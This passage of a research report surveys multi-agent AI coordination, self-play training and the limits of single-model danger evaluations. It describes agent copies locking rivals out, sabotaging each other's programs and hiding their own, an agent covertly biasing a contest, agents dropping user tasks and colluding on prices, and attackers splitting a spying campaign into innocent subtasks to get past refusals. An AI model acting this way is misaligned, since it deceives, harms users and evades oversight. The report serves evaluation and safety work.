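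A high rate of merged changes can therefore mean that agents have learned either to cooperate or to avoid each other. Anthropic's second measure, the share of an agent's files that others wrote, distinguishes the two. Neither measure tracks the quality of the games, which stayed poor even when coordination improved. More capable models weren't consistently better at working together, since Sonnet 5 did better than the larger Mythos Preview.

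Dividing work among copies of one model is also difficult because copies tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a team of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a program that simulates light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into the same failures. The same correlation weakens a majority vote, and in a team it leads to duplicated work.

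Agents can also overload whatever they share. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They all started running background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A forum where agents can agree on rules may prevent this, but agents can also use it to collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers. When they had a private channel, the agents openly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

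Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible instructions. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked rival accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own. Across 120 runs per model, most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Between copies of Mythos 5, 98% of conflicts ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

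In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which version ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers gave up the task their users had set, and no user had approved this arrangement. Agents in real runs in 2026 also coordinated without their developer's approval.

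## Self-play and joint training: gains stored in the weights

A group of models has to talk again for every new question, but a developer who trains a model on such exchanges has to run them only once. The training can be self-play or joint training, in which a model learns from debates or teamwork. The experiments below used open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, so frontier systems, which start from much more training, may not see gains of the same size.

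### Playing both sides of a game

Programs such as AlphaGo mastered board games largely by playing against themselves. The result of each game supplies the reward, so nobody has to write problems or check answers, and the opponent improves as fast as the player does. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether games can also teach a language model to reason. One model played both sides of three text-based games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation. The games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one side wins what the other loses. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

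The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The simplest training rule to apply after a game would make everything the winning side wrote more probable and everything the losing side wrote less probable. But when one side has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe, this rule would partly reward the model for playing that side. Subtracting the average score of both sides wouldn't help, because in a zero-sum game that average is always zero.

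SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average, called a *baseline*, for each role in each game. If the model scores $R$ in role $p$ of game $G$, the program updates the baseline $b$ and calculates the *advantage* $A$, which is how much better the model did than usual in that role:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R,\qquad A_{G,p}=R-b_{G,p}.$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the baseline changes. The program then moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

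$$\sum_{p}A_{G,p}\sum_{t\in T_p}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t),$$

where $T_p$ is the set of turns on which role $p$ moved, $y_t$ is the response on turn $t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave it. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

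Suppose the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then has an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for the second, whose position is harder. A loss has an advantage of −1.4 for the first player and −0.6 for the second.

Without the baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 or 200 training steps (the paper gives both figures), and it sometimes wrote only a move such as "bet". Its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, whereas with the baselines the average rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues blame the decline on the noisy updates that result when one model pursues two opposite goals.

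The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The tests contained no games, and each model took them alone. The middle column is a control in which the model imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
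| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

It seems to matter that the opponent improves too. When the model trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off below those from self-play. Training collapsed when the opponent played random moves. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 51% because the model always faced a recent version of itself.

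The first three models in the table are *base models*, trained to predict text but with little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have taught the base models much that ordinary training would also have taught them. Game results support this. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a program making random moves (24.5%). After self-play, it averaged 59.5% over six games, close to the 57.6% averaged by an instruction-trained model that had never played against itself.

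Liu and colleagues argue that specific habits of thought carry over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These habits became more common as scores rose, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't establish that the games caused the improvement in mathematics. Comparing this model with one trained on ordinary mathematics problems, using the same amount of computation, would better test what the games contribute.

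### Setting problems for a copy

The other main design splits the work between a *questioner*, which writes problems, and a *solver*, which attempts them. The questioner has to find problems of the right difficulty. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. A common reward for the questioner is

$$r=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

The reward is highest, at 1, for a problem that the solver gets right half the time ($p=0.5$). It falls to 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 for a problem that the solver gets right nine times in ten ($p=0.9$), and to 0 for one that it always or never solves. The solver learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem and shifting towards the better ones, so it learns nothing when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

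R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this reward. It trains two copies of a model in turn, a questioner and a solver, freezing one while the other learns. Nobody supplies the right answers, so R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct and takes $p$ to be the share of attempts that agree with it. If five of ten attempts agree, the questioner earns 1, and if nine do, it earns 0.2. R-Zero discards problems with too much or too little agreement, then rewards the solver for matching the most common answer on the rest.

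Agreement among the solver's answers is a weak check on whether a question is sound or an answer is correct. A badly worded question can earn full reward by splitting the solver's answers, and a problem that the solver gets wrong in the same way nine times in ten looks like an easy one with a known answer.

Other methods take the right answer from outside the model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes and solves small programming tasks, and running the code determines the correct answer. The tasks include predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program from examples. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents instead. A model reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question that the passage answers. The same model then has to answer the question without seeing the passage.

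| Method | Questioner and solver | What settles the answer | Reward at $p=0.5$ | Reward at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Two models | Agreement among the solver's answers | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Absolute Zero | One model in both roles | Running the code | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| SPICE | One model in both roles | The document | 1.0 | 0.28 |

Absolute Zero gives the questioner a reward of $1-p$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, so harder tasks earn more unless they are impossible. SPICE bases its reward on the variance of the solver's results, $p(1-p)$, so it peaks at $p = 1/2$, as R-Zero's does.

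Giving only the questioner a passage brings new facts into the exchange, just as dividing evidence among teammates does. Questions also become harder during training. Given a passage about eclipses, SPICE's questioner generated a question at step 50 about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Its question at step 480 was how far away a Sun-sized star must be for a moon of a given size and distance to cover it exactly.

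Liu, Jin and colleagues ran all three methods and evaluated them in the same way. The averages cover eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and each model again took the tests alone.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 25.2% |
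| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

The documents explain only part of SPICE's lead. Using Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. Keeping the documents but replacing SPICE's reward with Absolute Zero's also lowered the score, from 44.9% to 40.7%. SPICE's reward, which favors problems of suitable difficulty, therefore mattered about as much as the documents, which provide true answers.

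Training the questioner helped too, since the solver improved less when Liu, Jin and colleagues froze the questioner. In another test, they froze one role at step 200 and tried later versions of the other against it. Later solvers answered 85% of the frozen questioner's problems, up from 55%, and later questioners lowered the frozen solver's success rate from 55% to 35%. Because both roles improved, the success rate during joint training could have stayed about the same.

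Comparing scores between papers is risky because a base model's score depends heavily on the prompt and the marking. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 38.2% in SPIRAL's tests and 49.3% in SPICE's before further training. SPIRAL's training raised its score to 46.3%, still below SPICE's starting score. The ranking of methods within one paper is more reliable because all the models face the same conditions, but some of the gain may still come from learning to cope with the test's format.

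### Why long runs go wrong

In practice, the gains from a loop that makes its own problems fade, and then accuracy falls, even though the loop could in principle run forever. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. At several points they had the solver attempt 500 fresh mathematics problems eight times each.

| Round | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right | Different correct solutions per problem |
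|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The model's solutions became less varied as well as less accurate. Sampling many answers from the final model would therefore recover less of the lost accuracy, because more of the extra attempts repeat the same approach. Wang and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and decline in all six methods they followed, including Absolute Zero.

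One diagnosis is that the questioner keeps setting the same problems. R-Zero penalises near-duplicates, but it compares only the wording of questions in the current batch. The questioner can therefore reuse a problem from an earlier batch, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones. The share GPT-4o judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during R-Zero's training.

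R-Diverse keeps a memory of all earlier questions and penalises the questioner for repeating them. To detect repeats that are worded differently, a second model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, and the method compares the programs. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them. With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1% and fell to 42.9% by the fifth iteration, close to the untrained model's 42.6%. R-Diverse was still improving at that point and reached 52.6%. Without the penalty for repeating old questions and the practice on them, it reached only 49.6%.

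Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, tried a cruder remedy. They blocked a random 15% or 25% of the questioner's tokens, changing the selection with every batch, so that it couldn't settle into fixed phrases. With Qwen3-8B, blocking 25% raised the solver's average from 39.4% to 43.8%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% raised the average by one point and blocking 25% lowered it by nearly two, perhaps because a small model has more trouble writing sensible questions without its usual words. The questioner didn't become better at mathematics with either model. Writing problems of the right difficulty and solving them seem to be separate skills, and in a two-model system only the solver gets better at solving them.

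Faulty rewards are another explanation. R-Zero rewards its solver for matching the majority answer, and Liu, Jin and colleagues report that the accuracy of these answers falls from 79% to 63% during training. The method makes this problem more likely because it favours questions on which the solver's answers are split, where the majority is least reliable.

A learned judge can also go wrong. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model both wrote instructions and followed them, and a separate reward model scored the responses. With one such reward model, the model learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not the user needed a program. Kuba and colleagues added a second score, for which the original model checked each exchange against seven criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and whether the response addressed it. They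 report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. Their main experiment doesn't test that claim well, because it used a different reward model. In that experiment, the version with the second score won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model, and the version without it won 40.1%. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the existing Alpaca instructions won 40.9%, so self-play did about as well as training on existing data.

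Code and documents guard against false answers more directly. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that look up evidence in a search environment. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the questioner a few human-written examples and trains the solver on both human and generated problems of medium difficulty. Accuracy can decline even when the training answers are correct. Absolute Zero checks its answers by running code, and its accuracy still fell in the 15-round comparison.

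Wang and colleagues offer a more general diagnosis, which is that the loop runs out of new information. After each round they train a very small language model on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict. If $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average prediction error per token, the information gain of round $t$ is

$$C_t=\bar\ell(\text{round }t)-\bar\ell(\text{round }t-1).$$

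If the small model had learned the distribution $P$ of the earlier round perfectly, and the new round had distribution $Q$, this would equal

$$C_t=D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the new text is from the old. $H$ is entropy, which measures how varied the text is. The gain is near zero when a round repeats the previous one. It can also be near zero when the new text is different but much less varied.

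In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods, the gain fell below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The warning requires no answer key, so it is useful in loops that lack one. But it detects novelty rather than truth, and gibberish from the questioner would also be hard to predict.

Wang and colleagues used the measure in two ways. They stopped training once the gain had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds, and they gave more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.2% on seven mathematics tests with neither change, 51.3% with the weighting, 52.5% with the stopping rule and 53.6% with both, so most of the benefit came from stopping before the decline. Adding outside problems similar to those the model had failed raised the score to 55.7%, higher than any change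 to the closed loop had achieved.

These diagnoses are compatible. A questioner that repeats itself supplies little new information, and a solver that trains on its own majority answers mainly becomes more likely to repeat the answers it already tended to give. Varied questions can delay the decline, and stopping training early enough avoids it, but only material from outside the loop adds facts the model lacked.

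### Training on debates and group answers

Another way to store a gain is to have models debate or work together and then train them on the results. Samanta and colleagues trained a model to prefer the majority's reasoning in its own debates. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an answer key instead of a majority and trained the model both to solve problems and to debate.

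The model first answers each mathematics problem eight times. The method then takes one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, puts them in random order, and has the model write new responses after reading both. Training rewards correct answers in both stages. A model that tried to adopt the more popular answer would often fail at the second stage, because it sees each answer only once, in an order unrelated to which is correct.

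The aim is to break the martingale, the result that discussion leaves an agent's average belief unchanged if it merely counts the answers it reads. In the urn model, Liu, Chen and colleagues let the agent add $m$ extra balls for its own judgement of the arguments. If the urn holds $S$ balls and the agent reads $n$ answers, its expected belief in the right answer becomes

$$p+\frac{\delta}{S+n+m},$$

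where $\delta$ is the expected number of extra balls for the right answer minus $mp$, the number that would leave the belief unchanged. Suppose the urn holds five balls, three of them for the right answer. The agent reads one peer and adds one ball for its own verdict, which is right 80% of the time. Then $\delta$ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the belief rises from 60% to 0.6 + 0.2/7, or about 63%. Each further round adds less, because the urn keeps filling up. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote.

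The table gives averages over four mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B-Base. The control received the same reinforcement learning on the same problems, but without the debate stage.

| Training | One answer | Vote over 5 answers | Debate, 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| With self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

In this experiment, the model improved by 3.6 points when working alone and by 8.0 in debate. Debate did slightly worse than a vote over the agents' first answers after ordinary training, but 4.9 points better after self-debate training. Smaller models showed the same pattern with smaller gains. The solo gain may come partly from extra practice, since the debate stage doubled the number of responses that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote for each problem.

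A larger vote still did better than debate. Voting over 32 answers from the trained model (four on the easiest test) averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for the debate. A debate in which five agents answer and then revise once uses at most about as many tokens as 30 to 35 separate answers, and most of the debate's tokens go to reading. Training can teach a model to benefit from its peers' arguments, but in this case developers would have gotten better results by using the tokens for independent answers.

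In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026), Feng, Panaganti and colleagues have three different models answer a set of questions together, then train each one to imitate the group's answers. The improved models repeat the process, for three rounds in all. The training is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from the output of a stronger model or system. Users can then run a single model at a fraction of the group's cost.

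The researchers measured both kinds of gain over 15 tasks. The individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the groups by 14.9%. These averages overstate the evidence for gains from conversation, because debate was only one of four ways of combining the models. The other three, in which no model reads another's text, were sending each question to a single model, averaging the models' next-token predictions, and merging their weights.

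Some of the groups also started from a low base. Before training, three specialised models debating each other scored 68.9% on ARC, a set of school science questions, although they averaged 81.7% individually. In one version of the experiment, training raised the debate score to 72.3%, which was still below the models' original individual average.

Imitating a single teacher can also make the models more alike, and so less useful to each other. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues therefore trained the models on a mixture of the group's answers, the best single model's answers and each model's own answers. The mixture did 4.7% better on average than imitating the group alone.

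### Training for the group's result

A model that answers well alone may not be a good team member. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's value to a group by removing it and seeing how far the group's score falls. The paper compares this value with the model's score alone, across five sets of models, twelve methods of working together and twelve tests. The two had no statistically significant relationship in 12 of 15 settings, and a weak one in the other three. Removing a member is an imperfect measure, since two strong models with the same knowledge can each look dispensable while the other remains. But the result agreed with measures that needed more computation because they also tried smaller groups.

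Their training method rewards a model when its group gives a good answer, whatever the model would have answered alone. One model learns while its partners stay fixed. In principle, its reward should be its own contribution, the group's score $R$ minus the score $b$ that the partners would have achieved without it. The training program, however, compares each of $K$ attempts at a question with the average attempt, so $b$ cancels:

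$$(R_j-b)-\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}(R_l-b)=R_j-\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}R_l.$$

For example, if the group succeeds in six of eight attempts, a success counts as 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and a failure as 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, however good the partners are. The developer never has to run the group without the model.

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B with three larger open models as partners. They tested eight tasks under each of three ways of working together. Group performance improved by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the arrangement, about three times the gain from the best alternative. Training the model on its own answers sometimes improved its solo performance but worsened the group's. The benefit of group training persisted when the partners were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can learn teamwork with one set of partners and apply it with stronger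 ones. Only the 27-billion-parameter model was trained this way, so the result doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain.

A group's final score gives little guidance about which messages helped. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, address this with a method called CoSIR, which scores each message separately. Several copies of a model have to choose the option with the highest total in a table of ratings, and each copy sees only part of the table. A program calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent has seen and heard. A message is worth the amount by which it reduces the team's *surprisal*,

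$$\Phi=-\sum_i\log_2 P(\text{correct option}\mid\text{what agent }i\text{ knows}).$$

Suppose one agent reveals a rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. Repeating the rating is worth nothing because everyone already knows it. The program scores a question by what a truthful reply would be worth. It gives no credit for a helpful guess made without evidence, and it penalises invented ratings.

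This training targets the failure seen in hidden-profile tests, where agents don't mention what only they know or don't use what others tell them. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven group tasks they had not practised, including HiddenBench. All three models improved on every task. Their general abilities changed little, so the gain appeared in group evaluations but hardly at all in tests of a single model.

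The same reward could make agents easier to mislead. The program scores an agent's private choice as if every report from its teammates were true. An agent that acts on a teammate's false rating can get as much reward for its choice as one that acts on a true rating. The separate penalty for invented ratings discourages lying among the copies in training, but it doesn't teach them to detect a dishonest partner.

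## Which gains a test of one model detects

Developers judge how dangerous a new model could be mainly by testing one copy of it at a time. These tests measure any gain that training has stored in the weights. How well they reflect what a group of copies could do depends on how much computation the single copy gets and whether it has all the facts and tools the group would have.

### How developers test a model before release

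In a typical capability evaluation, one agent gets a task, a set of tools and a limit on tokens or steps. A program or another model marks the result, and the developer averages several runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, gives the settings for many such tests. On DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 research questions, the agent could search the web, open pages and run code, with a limit of a million tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, it operated a computer by mouse and keyboard for at most 500 steps, and Anthropic averaged five runs.

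*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and it can matter more than the choice of model. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Opus 5 scored 29.6% when it could only look at the image and 83.0% when it could also crop the image and run code. Faults in the testing program can also hide abilities. Anthropic's program for a test on business documents had been cutting off files longer than 100 pages, and scores rose significantly after the fix. In another test, models sometimes left out the tags marking the start and end of their report, so complete reports were scored as empty.

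Safeguards also make ability harder to measure, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic therefore keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, without safeguards. The finished Opus 5 refused a test of running an online influence campaign, so testers needed the helpful-only version to find that the model was well below the level such a campaign needs.

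For some dangers, evaluators run *uplift trials*, in which people attempt a task with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Teams also reported trouble with the product and its tools, so even a trial with skilled people may understate what a model can contribute.

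### Where each gain appears

The table shows, based on the findings for each form of exchange, whether each of three kinds of test would detect the gain. "Repeated attempts" means that one model answers many times without seeing its earlier answers, and a vote or a checker picks the final answer.

| Source of the gain | One attempt | Repeated attempts with a vote or checker | Group evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
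| Self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on debates | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Training for teamwork | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Debate | No | Usually all of it | Yes |
| Critique | Partly, if the model checks its own work | Mostly, if a good checker exists | Yes |
| Pooling facts that agents hold separately | Only if one agent gets all the facts | Only if one agent gets all the facts | Yes |
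| Dividing a large job | Only if one agent's budget covers the job | Only if each attempt's budget covers the job | Yes, including the time saved |

The last row shows why evaluators can't always replace a group with the same number of independent attempts. If a job takes five million tokens and each attempt may use one million, five independent attempts will all stop a fifth of the way through. Voting or checking can't produce a finished job from them, because they all cover the same part. Five agents that each take a different part might finish. The fair comparison for that group is one agent with a budget of five million tokens.

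The entry for critique is "mixed" because revision sometimes produces an answer that no number of fresh attempts would have reached. QED succeeded twice where single attempts had failed, and these may be examples, but the budgets were far from equal.

### The case that little is missed

In principle, one agent can do a group's work in sequence by writing the first member's answer, then the second's, then comparing and revising them. If it has the same weights, facts and tools as the group, and enough tokens, it should be able to do anything the group can.

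Let $G(B)$ be the group's score with a total budget of $B$ tokens. Let $S(B)$ be the best score that one model can reach with the same budget and no exchange, whether in one long run or in many separate attempts. An evaluator measures $\hat S(b)$, the score from an imperfect test with a smaller budget $b$. The amount by which the test understates the group is

$$G(B)-\hat S(b)=\underbrace{[G(B)-S(B)]}_{\text{exchange}}+\underbrace{[S(B)-S(b)]}_{\text{budget}}+\underbrace{[S(b)-\hat S(b)]}_{\text{elicitation}}.$$

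Most evidence from matched budgets suggests the first term is small or negative. If that holds for the model being tested, only the other two terms matter, and an evaluator can reduce both by using more tokens and putting more effort into elicitation, without building a group.

A group evaluation tests only a few of the many possible ways to arrange a team, so a poor result may only mean that the evaluator chose a bad arrangement. A generous test of one model, if it does set an upper limit on what the group can do, covers every arrangement of that model's copies at once.

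Anthropic came close to testing the bound when it compared single Opus 5 agents with a team of ten on BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the open web. Each agent in the team saw the question, had the same search tools, could message the others and could use up to a million tokens. The team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single-agent result. The single-agent runs included one with a limit of ten million tokens, equal to the team's combined limit. But Anthropic also reports that teams cost more to reach a given score, so token use was not equal even when the limits were, and part of the gain may come from extra searching. On this test, at least, the score of a single agent with a large token limit was a good estimate of the team's score.

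The single agent's result was a poor guide to how fast the team could finish. By Anthropic's estimate, which counts only the slowest agent's computing and tool time, ten agents finished 5.9 times as quickly as the single agent with the ten-million-token limit. Giving one agent as many tokens as a group therefore doesn't show what the group can achieve by a deadline. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay by Anderson for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says speed matters most in cyberattacks, because agents working in parallel can take more actions before defenders respond.

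The bound is also not a theorem, because a single agent can't forget what it has read. A critic that has never seen the author's reasoning may notice a mistake that the author would repeat. An evaluator could clear the agent's context and show it only the finished work, but the agent would then be reading output from another context, which is an exchange. We therefore need experiments to tell whether $G(B)$ exceeds $S(B)$, and the answer could change with the model.

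### Where the bound fails

**Test budgets can be much smaller than those of deployed groups.** In Anthropic's multi-agent programming test, an agent had the same limit of a million tokens whether it worked alone or in a team of five, so the team could use up to five times as much. Small tests are especially misleading about rare successes. Suppose an agent breaks into a certain system in 2% of attempts. Ten attempts will all fail 82% of the time, and the evaluator may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who runs 100 copies will succeed at least once with probability

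$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87,$$

even if the copies never communicate. To rule out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need to see 149 failures in a row.

Those figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the 2% is an average over many systems, and attempts always succeed on one in fifty of them and never on the rest, extra attempts on the same system add nothing. Evaluators therefore need many attempts per task as well as many tasks. Where that costs too much, they can plot the score against the budget and extend the curve, but it may flatten or steepen beyond the largest budget they tested.

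**When facts or tools are split between agents, a test of one model can overstate or understate what the group can do.** As the hidden-profile tests showed, a test that puts all the facts in one context can overstate the group's ability, which is a safe error for an evaluator who wants an upper limit. Testing each agent with only its own permissions can understate that ability, which is the dangerous error. Suppose one agent in a company can read customer records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record when tested alone, but together they can if the first sends the record to the second in a message.

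Testing one agent with both sets of permissions again gives an upper bound on what the separate agents are able to do, but not on what they are willing to do. Agents that each see only a harmless-looking part of a plan may comply even when an agent that sees the whole plan might refuse. Anderson describes a hacking group that exploited this in a spying campaign disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, then gave those to other Claude agents.

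**One run can leave findings for the next.** Evaluators usually treat runs as separate, and average over them. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of discovering a trick that solves the task, and that a run which knows the trick always succeeds. If every run starts from nothing, 100 runs produce two successes on average. If the first run to find the trick leaves a note that all later runs read, run $j$ succeeds unless it and every run before it have failed to find the trick. The expected number of successes is

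$$\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(1-0.98^{\,j}\right)\approx 57.5.$$

The model's chance of discovering the trick has not changed, but the average success rate has risen from 2% to 57.5%. An evaluator can still bound what the chain of runs might find by giving one agent the combined budget of all 100 runs. To do this, the evaluator must know that the runs are connected, and in 2026 agents found ways to connect runs that their developers had meant to keep apart.

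**Users can combine models from different developers.** The budget argument assumes that every member has the same weights. Suppose an attack has two steps, finding a flaw and then exploiting it. Model A finds flaws 60% of the time and exploits them 10% of the time, while model B's rates are reversed. If the steps are independent, either model alone completes the attack 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the time. If A finds the flaw and B exploits it, the pair succeeds 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.

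More computation can make up some of the difference. If A can tell when an exploit works and tries the second step six times, it succeeds at that step with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, and at the whole attack 28% of the time. But if A can never do the second step, no amount of computation will help. Real models have similarly uneven strengths. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 became better at identifying software vulnerabilities but is still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Opus 5's safeguards let any user search source code for flaws. A user could then give the results to another company's model that is better at exploiting them, and neither company would learn what the two models can do together by testing only its own.

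How much a mix of models adds in practice is uncertain. The debate experiments with mixed teams are a poor guide because they used single questions, which give one model fewer chances to take over where another is weak.

### Estimating the shortfall

An evaluator can measure the exchange and budget terms directly by running the same tasks in several ways. Suppose there are 200 programming tasks. Every agent can run public tests on its work, and a task counts as solved if the final submission passes hidden tests. The figures below are invented.

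| Procedure | Token limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard budget | 1 million | 40% |
| One agent, larger budget | 10 million | 52% |
| Ten independent agents | 10 million in total | 55% |
| Ten communicating agents | 10 million in total | 61% |

The standard test understates the communicating team's performance by 21 points. Ten agents working without communicating gain 15 of those points when a program submits whichever result passes the most public tests. The other six points are the exchange effect.

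The comparison has to be fair in other ways too. The scoring rule favours the independent agents if they succeed when any one of them is correct but the team may submit only one result. If a model chooses among the ten separate results, its tokens should count toward the total. The evaluator should also check how many tokens each procedure used, because an agent with a limit of ten million may stop after three million.

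Running all the procedures on the same tasks makes the result more precise. Suppose the team solved 24 tasks that the independent agents missed, and missed 12 that they solved. On the other 164 tasks the two had the same outcome. The difference is 12 tasks in 200, or six points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{24+12-(24-12)^2/200}}{200}\approx 0.030.$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.2 to 11.8 points, with its lower end barely above zero. If the evaluator had used different tasks for the two procedures, the standard error would have been 4.9 points, and chance could easily have explained the result. To detect an effect half as large with the same rate of disagreement, the evaluator would need about 765 tasks. That is expensive when each agentic task uses ten million tokens, which may be one reason few such comparisons exist.

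The evaluator can also express the exchange effect as extra token budget. Going from one agent to ten independent ones multiplied the tokens by ten, or 3.3 doublings, and added 15 points, about 4.5 points per doubling. If that rate continued, six more points would take another 1.3 doublings, so the team at ten million tokens would perform about as well as independent agents at 25 million. A developer that wanted to keep testing without groups could multiply its test budget by 2.5 as a margin, and occasionally repeat the group comparison to check that the margin is still large enough.

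A small gain in accuracy can look large on other scales. The evaluator METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. If one agent completes 50% of tasks of a given length and a group completes 57%, the group's odds of success are 57 to 43, so its horizon is about a third longer.

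These figures would describe only the team the evaluator built. A better arrangement, or a model trained to cooperate, could have a larger exchange effect, so evaluators should repeat the estimate when the arrangement or the model changes.

### What developers publish

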